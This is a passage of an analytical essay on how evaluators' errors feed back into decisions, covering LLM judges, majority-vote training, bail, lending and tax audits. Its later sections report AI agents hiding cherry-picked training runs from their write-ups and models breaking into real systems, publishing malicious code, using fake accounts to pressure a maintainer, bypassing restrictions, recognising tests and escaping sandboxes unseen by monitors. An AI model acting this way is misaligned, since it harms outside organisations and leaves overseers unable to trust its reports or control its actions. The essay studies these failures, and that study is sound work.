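The human grades alone give a pass rate of 178 ÷ 200, also 89 percent, with a variance of 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 200. The margin is again 4.3 points. The human grades corrected a misleading figure of 95 percent, but the judge added almost nothing to them.

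A better version of the method weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are, here at about half. This reduces the margin to 4.1 points, the same as 229 human grades would give without a judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted version when the grades are pass or fail and the human sample is random. They also prove that if the judge is right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, using the judge can at most halve the number of human grades needed for the same precision, however many verdicts it gives.

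This condition is less demanding than it sounds. In the example, 89 percent of the answers are good, so a judge that passed every answer without reading it would be right 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the judge in the example.

The limit of two comes from the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The judge can multiply the value of the human grades by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²), and

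*ρ*² = [P(bad | judge fails it) − P(bad | judge passes it)] × [P(judge fails it | bad) − P(judge fails it | good)]

If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, then at least half of the answers it fails must be good. The judge's errors are the bad answers it passes and the good answers it fails, while the model's errors are all the bad answers. The bad answers that the judge passes count in both totals, so it must fail at least as many good answers as bad ones. For a judge that does better than chance, the first bracket is then at most one half. The second is at most 1, so *ρ*² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most two.

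The judge in the example makes 10 mistakes for every 11 the model makes. An extended version of the theorem limits its multiplier to at most 2.2, but the actual multiplier is only about 1.15 because the judge catches few of the bad answers. The next table shows how other judges would do with the same model.

| Bad answers the judge catches | Good answers it wrongly fails | What 200 human grades are worth | Margin of error |
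|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 | 4.3 points |
| 27% (the example) | 2.2% | 229 | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 2% | 297 | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 1% | 952 | 2.0 points |

A good judge can save a lot of human work, but human grades are needed to find out whether the judge is good. In tests on a general-knowledge exam and a set of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible multiplier almost always stayed below two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They expect larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

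*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate. These rates may differ between kinds of output, and 200 human grades give only a rough estimate of them. The judge in the example caught 6 of the 22 bad answers in the sample, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 48 percent.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's error can change enough between models to reverse their ranking, so a developer can't safely skip the human grades for the next model by assuming that the error will be the same. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of a set of true-or-false questions, and two better models are right on 85 and 95 percent, including every question that the judge gets right. The judge marks a model wrong wherever the model corrects one of the judge's errors. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer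 as the judge on 15 percent of the questions, so the judge scores it at 95 percent. The stronger model does so on only 5 percent, so the judge scores it at 85 percent.

Human grades are also scarce in research on judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compares judges with reference scores for 54 sets of code, but acknowledges that human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39, so most of the test measures agreement between models. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that no human audited its scoring decisions, and advises readers to give more weight to the results that do not depend on a model to match complaints to errors.

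### Training on a model's own verdicts

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers now also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training and as filters for artificial training data. A mistaken verdict then distorts a score, and training also makes the mistake more common.

*Majority-vote rewards* are a simple case of a model grading its own answers. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.

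Suppose a model has 100 questions to practise on. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 70 percent of the time. With enough attempts at each question, a majority vote over the model's answers will be right on the first group and wrong on the second. Training makes the winning answer more common until the model always gives it.

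| | Answers that match the majority | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 48% |
| After training on majority votes | 100% | 60% |
| After training on correct answers | 100% | 100% |

The early gain is real because training makes the model reliable on the 60 questions where it already leaned towards the right answer. But training also removes the right answers the model sometimes gave to the other 40, and the model's growing agreement with itself doesn't reveal this loss.

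Accuracy can also fall after the early gain. A model that answered "7" to every question would always agree with itself, so it would get the full reward with hardly any correct answers. As long as the model's answers to some questions still vary, answering "7" every time gets more reward than trying to solve each question. If the model drifts towards this by chance, the reward will reinforce the drift, and accuracy can collapse while the reward keeps rising.

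A mechanical checker, such as a program that tests code or verifies a proof, prevents this because its verdict does not depend on the model's own judgment. A model that always answers "7" gets a reward only when 7 is correct. The checker also rewards the right answers that the model gives 30 percent of the time, so they become more common, as in the last row of the table. It cannot reward a right answer that the model never gives, and it can reward a wrong one if its tests are incomplete.

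Goel and colleagues used four small models to label training data for three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The small models had already trained on the tasks, so they started with an average accuracy of 79.2 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the larger ones. After training on the small models' labels, the larger models reached 82.5 percent, better than their teachers, so a student doesn't have to inherit all its teacher's mistakes. Training on the correct labels would have brought them to 86.3 percent. The gains were largest on tasks where the teacher and student had initially made different mistakes.

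*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a related problem with leaderboards for search systems. Researchers first check a judge and find that it agrees with human assessors. Builders then add similar judges to their own systems, to rank results or choose training data. Human assessors confirm that the systems improve. But the leaderboard now partly measures how closely each system matches the judge, and the original check did not include systems like these.

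The article recommends checking the judge against new human grades of the current systems in every round. It argues that ensembles and judges from other model families are not enough, because builders can copy any automated judge into their systems, whereas human judgment stays outside them. But builders can also train on existing human grades, so the protection comes mainly from the grades being new.

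### AI research agents and their reviewers

Some AI agents now carry out whole research projects and report on their own success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a mechanically scored test of this kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

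GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reported better results than these because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept those that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left out its repeats.

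The mechanical score was an outside check on the verdict, but the agents chose which runs to report. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average, even if the method does nothing and every run is scored correctly. To correct for this, someone has to count all the runs, or repeat the chosen one and use the new score.

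Much research has no mechanical score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the agents' work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each project. They did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

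The agents also had reviews from other models throughout. One reviewer, a copy of the model, was given only the finished paper and a conference's review form, much like the new conversation in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, such as hand-picked test cases and conclusions too broad for the evidence. However, its verdict was mostly "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts, and it listed the serious problems among many minor ones.

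The agents made poor use of these reviews. They usually added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither tried a fundamentally different approach. They also had access to several outside AI reviewers. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An independent and fairly accurate reviewer can therefore fail to correct a system that decides which criticism to act on.

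Models did catch some errors in each other's work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper model working on part of the project, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check subagents' reports, and it caught all five before the final draft because it had access to the underlying work. A reviewer that sees only the paper lacks that access. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark of research agents, warns that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran its experiments as described. Such a reviewer would also have had little chance of noticing Sol's unreported runs.

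The study by Kirgis and colleagues is small, and the experts knew they were grading an AI's answer to a question they had already answered themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. Newer models may do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

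The rejections are also weak evidence of whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. It would be useful to have the AI reviewers grade the authors' own papers on the same two questions, because a reviewer with good judgment should rate them clearly higher than the agents' versions.

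## Evidence from bail, lending and tax audits

A judge who refuses everyone bail can look accurate, because defendants in jail nearly always get to court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Of the defendants who were refused bail, only 0.01 percent missed court, typically because they had escaped or died. Nobody knows how many of the other detained defendants would have appeared if released.

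In the *selective labels* problem, earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The problem becomes a selection loop when a court trains software on its records and then uses the software's predictions to decide whom to release.

### Lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju, who also worked on the search for confident errors, and several new co-authors proposed a way round the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, *contraction*, makes use of the fact that some judges release more people than others. It works as follows:

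1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge.
2. Rank the defendants whom that judge released by the model's prediction of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share still free matches the release rate of a stricter judge.
4. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed court, and compare this with the stricter judge's record.

Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 100 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 70 miss court. The model picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. If 45 of those 100 missed court, the model would have left 800 people free, of whom 55 missed court, which is fewer than the strict judge's 70. These outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

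The comparison relies on the assumption that the two judges hear similar cases, which is reasonable if the court assigns cases roughly at random. The cases should then be alike even in ways the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom.

A less obvious limitation is that the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail throughout the calculation, although the model might have released some of them. The test therefore measures how well the lenient judge and the model do together. If the judge detained someone for a good reason that is missing from the records, the model's results benefit from that decision.

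Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, so we can see whether those defendants miss court. From the strict judge's cases alone, the number who would miss court if everyone were released could be between 70 and 270. The lenient judge's cases narrow this range to between 100 and 200. But if every judge would detain a defendant, comparing judges can't show whether that defendant would miss court if released.

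*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises this work and a related 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues as finding that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. This describes what would have happened if judges had followed the algorithm, and they may not. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they detained.

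### Filling in the missing outcomes

A developer training a model on bail records must decide how to handle detained defendants. Steging and Zbiegień compared five options and also applied them to people who stayed in jail for related reasons, such as being unable to pay bail.

| What the developer does with detained defendants | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Keeps the record that they came to court | They would all have come if released |
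| Records them as having missed court | None of them would have come |
| Leaves them out | They are like the people who were free |
| Leaves them out, and gives more weight to released people who resemble them | Everyone had some chance of release, and the data include everything that affected it |
| Copies the outcomes of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity is a good one |

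They trained three types of model with each option. The choice of option changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, and nobody can tell from the records which option is right.

The first option teaches a model that high-risk defendants are reliable, because they were brought to court from jail. The second creates a verdict loop, because the earlier judge's decision to detain someone becomes evidence that it was correct. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the two options might still be useful as lower and upper limits. In the lenient judge example, these limits are 100 and 200 failures.

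The weighting option resembles importance weighting, but the developer has to estimate the chances of release from the same records because nobody set them in advance. Weighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving the detained defendants out. This similarity is not evidence that leaving them out is harmless, because judges see much more information than the dataset contains, and weights cannot correct for reasons that nobody recorded.

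None of the models predicted well. On people whose behaviour the court had observed, they scored about 10 or 11 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. On people whose behaviour it had not observed, all three types of model scored highest when the developer had kept the original labels, but this is almost meaningless because the test used those same labels as the correct answers.

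Hospitals can have the same problem when they record untested patients as healthy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, chosen at random. The records will show about 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records will treat the second group as half as likely to be ill and may recommend even fewer tests for it.

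Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a correction that estimates missing test results and accounts for each patient's chance of being tested. They tried it on the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90 percent of whom had been tested for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Because most results were known, they could hide some of them to mimic biased testing and measure how well the correction worked. It reduced the gap in performance between groups without reducing overall accuracy. But it learns nothing about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

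### Borrowers who never get a loan

A lender has no repayment record for the applicants it turned down. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. If a model predicts correctly for 90 percent of the 600 people a lender approves and 65 percent of the 400 it rejects, its accuracy across all 1,000 is 80 percent, but the lender can measure only the 90 percent accuracy among those it approved.

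*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* describes several ways in which a whole group of applicants can end up permanently shut out:

- **Missing history.** The first dataset contains nobody from the group who repaid a loan. In one simulation, a group that made up 15 percent of the population never got a loan, however often the lender retrained the model. A standard measure of accuracy, calculated on the data the lender had collected, did not reveal the problem.
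- **Bad records.** Suppose 70 of every 100 people in a group would repay, but the data wrongly show 40 percent of those 70 as defaulting. Only 42 appear to be good borrowers, so a lender that requires a better than even chance of repayment rejects the whole group.
- **A temporary policy.** A lender raises its standards during a recession. The group then drops out of the new data, and later models go on rejecting it.
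- **A change in the applicants or the form.** Applicants may no longer have to prove that they own a home, for example, while the model still relies on that information.

Approving some rejected applicants at random would help, but if every rejected applicant has the same small chance, a small group may take years to show up in the data. If a lender rejects 10,000 people a year and each has a 1 percent chance of approval, a group of 200 among them would get about two loans. The paper also discusses giving better chances to the applicants the model rates lowest, since they are the least likely to get a loan any other way, but they are also the ones the model predicts will default.

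Trial loans are worth the money only if enough similar people will apply later. Suppose a group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 90 or 50 percent, and the lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $400 on one that is not. Loans to the group would lose $50 each on average, so a lender that considers each applicant separately will refuse them all. Twenty trial loans would cost $1,000 on average and would nearly always reveal the true rate. If the rate is 90 percent, each later loan earns $50 on average. With 1,000 more applicants, the trial would add almost $25,000 in later profit on average, but with only 20 more it would add at most $500, less than it cost. The lender therefore has the least financial reason to correct its mistakes about small groups.

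Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, shows that when a decision-maker ignores differences between individuals, the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early approvals are worth more because they can inform more later decisions.

The calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers. Those who default may be left with debt and damaged credit, and they may have taken the loan because the lender's offer suggested they could afford it. An alternative is *recourse*, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be approved. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* finds that recourse works best when the change makes repayment more likely. Otherwise, applicants may learn how to get approved without becoming more likely to repay. The paper tested both remedies on simulated data, so it does not establish what either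 would cost a real lender.

People also react to decisions in ways that random approval may not undo. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that groups with low acceptance rates may stop applying. A lender that approves rejected applicants at random will learn nothing about people who no longer apply. Rejection can also change the facts about a person, because someone without a loan cannot build a credit history by repaying one. About 26 million Americans are in this position. Feedback can also help, since a borrower who gets a loan and repays it will have a better credit score next time.

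### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long had an outside check on how it selects tax returns for audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe two separate IRS audit programmes. In one, a scoring formula helps select returns that probably understate the tax owed. In the other, the IRS randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year within categories based on income and tax credits, and audits them almost line by line.

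The random audits let the IRS find new kinds of underpayment and estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. One such estimate was $441 billion. The IRS also trains its scoring formula on the random audits, not on the audits the formula selected, so the formula's mistakes about who underpays cannot persist by determining its training data.

The drawback of random audits is that many find nothing. Working with the IRS, Henderson and colleagues tested whether one programme could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small test population in which the correct tax was already known. Each year, every algorithm they tested chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received the results after a delay, and estimated the average underpayment for the whole population. All the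 algorithms chose at random for the first two years because no results had come back yet.

In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate, and spread is its standard deviation over 20 repeats. The last column is √(bias² + spread²).

| How the algorithm chose returns and made its estimate | Extra tax found | Audits that changed the bill by less than $200 | Bias | Spread | Combined error |
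|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Highest predicted underpayment, estimate from the model | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| One in ten random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| One in ten random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% |

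The greedy method in the second row found the most tax, although its lead over the three methods below it could have been due to chance. Henderson and colleagues think the variety of tax returns gave it some unplanned exploration. But it estimated the population poorly. Its error of 16.4 percent would be about $72 billion in a tax gap of $441 billion. Ranking returns by an optimistic estimate left a bias of more than 15 percent. It also led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom the predictions were least certain, without finding more tax.

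Henderson and colleagues designed *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, which sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It picks a group at random, favouring the high-risk ones, then a return at random within it. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so the IRS can remove the bias by importance weighting. Audits chosen this way found more than three times as much tax as purely random audits, with about 1.7 times the spread.

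Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes unless they are guaranteed to be unbiased. Their own figures complicate the choice of method, because one of the biased methods had the smallest combined error. I still think they are right about a tax authority that has no other way to check its estimates. A bias can persist for years, whereas random errors tend to cancel out, and the researchers could measure the bias only because they had a large random sample for comparison.

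The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the cost of an outside check. Over the seven years in which the methods differed, choosing all 4,200 returns at random found $30.9 million less than the greedy method, or about $7,400 per audit. The IRS might give up more than this in practice, because it can look for the worst cases among all taxpayers instead of 10,000. Audits also take up honest taxpayers' time and worry them, and an audit that finds nothing wrong may make them less willing to comply in future.

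These costs have made the random programme a target for cuts. Henderson and colleagues reported that its sample had been shrinking and was under pressure to shrink further. The law gives the programme some protection by requiring many federal agencies to estimate their improper payments. Guidelines from 2018 called for statistically valid estimates with a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points, though later guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

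Even a random sample of audits can miss underpayment. Wealthy people may hide income in ways that a line-by-line examination misses, and the IRS adjusts its estimates to allow for what auditors don't find.

Online platforms can take random samples more easily, because reviewing a post does not require its author to do anything. Suppose a classifier removes the posts it considers harmful and leaves 10 million online. If reviewers check a random 3,000 of those and find six harmful ones, the classifier has missed about 20,000, with a 95 percent range of roughly 7,000 to 44,000. But if the classifier learned from the same reviewers' past decisions, the reviewers may overlook the same harmful posts it does.

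## What AI developers' own records show

Outsiders rarely have anything like the IRS's random audits to show them how AI models misbehave. They rely mostly on cases that somebody noticed and the developer chose to publish. These cases are poor evidence of how often misbehavior occurs, but several reports from 2026 describe in detail how a model kept acting on a mistaken belief.

### Break-ins during an exercise

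Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find information hidden on a practice network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. This false assurance worked like a seed, because the models took it as given before they gathered any data.

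Anthropic has investigated three of the incidents in depth. To find out what caused each attack, its researchers restarted the model from points in the original record, changed what it saw, and watched what it did next.

| Model | Belief that licensed the action | Sign that it was wrong | What changed the model's behaviour in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Most of what came back looked real | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet |
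| An internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines were part of the exercise | Genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was a permitted target | The exercise was about a fictional company | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The installations could have shown Mythos 5 that the all-clear was false, but it took them for scripted events in the exercise. It also treated realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation, so very little that it was likely to see could have corrected it. This is a verdict loop because Mythos 5 relied on its belief to interpret the evidence against that belief.

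The model could read the evidence correctly outside the incident. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. As with self-attribution bias, the model judged the material differently when it was no longer part of its own work.

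The research model investigated at length whether its surroundings were real, but it counted only 31 percent of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy counted 66 percent. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same observations as the real one, so no test could have ruled it out. The model could still have estimated how likely it was that anyone had built such a replica, and what its actions would do if nobody had.

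### When a changed belief does not change the action

In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time either way. Only the plain statement stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

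The research model responded much more to what it believed. In the original run, it eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, allowing ten actions, the model stopped in 5.5 percent of replays. It stopped in none of them when the researchers added to its reasoning a statement that the internet was simulated, and in all of them when they added a statement that the internet was real.

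The research model seems to have gone ahead with its attack because it believed that nothing was real. For Mythos 5, that belief looks at least partly like an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway. When researchers got Mythos 5 to admit some chance of real harm and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent. It also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

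Anthropic revised its explanation because of this evidence. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now says the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The difference affects which remedy would work. Clearer evidence about its surroundings might have stopped the research model sooner, but Mythos 5 also needed a firm limit on what it could do. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time after three more turns of its own work. When the research model's instructions let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it always ended the exercise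 soon after its original target went offline. It was similar in this way to the learners that can ask a mentor for help.

### How the errors came to light

Apart from the research model's late reversal, people had to find these errors afterwards. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents. The review missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered those runs in August while gathering records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

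One of Anthropic's existing monitors, a Claude model that reads records after the event, would probably have missed the most serious case. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, though. For the research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it, and flagged nothing when given the actions alone. A monitor probably needs to evaluate the actions both with and without the explanation. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch these cases reliably. However, Anthropic built them after most of the incidents, so this result is weaker evidence of how they would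 perform on an unfamiliar one.

Tests before release had given no warning either. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Running more of the usual tests would not have revealed this kind of gap in the threat model.

The same gap affected an earlier decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting limits and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, by no more than the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of these exercises scored 2.8 on a test for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a ten-point scale where lower is better.

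### Tests without the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident, although it had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

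In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is consistent with the replays in which evidence changed the model's statements without changing its actions.

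In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from ordinary tasks. These included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Claude's mistaken assumption seems to have been about permission, not about whether the website was real. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction that was itself a reason to stop.

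Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to a summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The summary also reports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, although real users give vague instructions every day.

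The suspension protects outsiders but leaves less evidence. If every test takes place offline, a model that assumes it is in a simulation will always be right, and the tests will include no cases where that assumption is dangerous. Anthropic suspects that models already learn from training to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many training tasks use imitation websites and applications.

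### A model that helped to debug its own tests

Models also affect the software that measures them. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests of its abilities.

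Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant: models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if it relies on any tests that the model had helped repair. The first doesn't depend on those tests, but it relies on experience with earlier models.

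Both reasons concern deliberate sabotage, but a model could also distort its results unintentionally. Engineers tend to look for a bug when a score seems too low, but they may not notice a bug that makes a score too high. If the model proposes the fix for a low score and also helps interpret the new score, one misunderstanding can affect both. The card warns that busy teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

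Opus 4.6 had roughly reached Anthropic's thresholds on automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey to judge that ability when deciding whether to release the model. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Faulty test software would not directly change their answers, though they all worked for the developer.

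Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that openness does not replace oversight. He called for independent evaluators with real authority. Such evaluators would address the circularity better than a second Claude model checking the code, provided they could run their own tests on software the model had not touched.

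According to the card, Anthropic was watching the risk and developing ways to reduce it. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic announced changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), including blocking dangerous actions in real time and monitoring more of its internal use. These measures may catch a model that tampers with a test, but they leave the model involved in testing. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records in September, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment.

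### Tests that the model recognises

Even a test that works properly can mislead if the model knows it is a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure includes any case in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it was sure or behaved differently as a result.

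Anthropic's own figure for the same model, Mythos 5.2, is lower because it measures something narrower. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 reached the required score in 43 percent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

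The size of the effect matters because it determines how much misbehavior tests can miss. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in half of the situations it classifies as real, but never in those it flags as possible tests. If it flags 96 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 2 percent of them, and 100 independent tests will have a 13 percent chance of revealing nothing. Although the testers chose the cases, almost none of them cover situations that the model classifies as real.

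A model's suspicion that its environment is fake can also make its behaviour look worse. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. They might have acted better on the real internet, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was fake too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

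Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible after a summer in which models made that claim and were wrong. But the advice helps only with failures that appear during a test, and good behaviour from a model that suspects it is in a simulation remains hard to interpret.

Monitoring models in use might provide better evidence, since developers can then observe cases that the model takes to be real. AISI's results suggest that such monitoring is also getting harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape a restricted computing environment. In the least protected version, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for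 earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of runs. Its developer's usual safeguards were also switched off.

### Agreement without adequate evidence

The incidents changed Anthropic's official assessment. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". The August *Risk Report* gives the argument for this rating.

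In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

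These two judgments are compatible. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce the answer "low" 99 percent of the time if the risk was low, and 80 percent of the time if it was higher. A "low" result would then multiply the odds that the risk was low by only 1.24, so most of a reviewer's confidence would have to come from somewhere else. For now, it can come from the models' limited capabilities, but these will become less reassuring as models improve. This reassurance also assumes that models are not hiding what they can do, and the *Risk Report* lists stronger hidden capabilities among the things that could make its assessment wrong.

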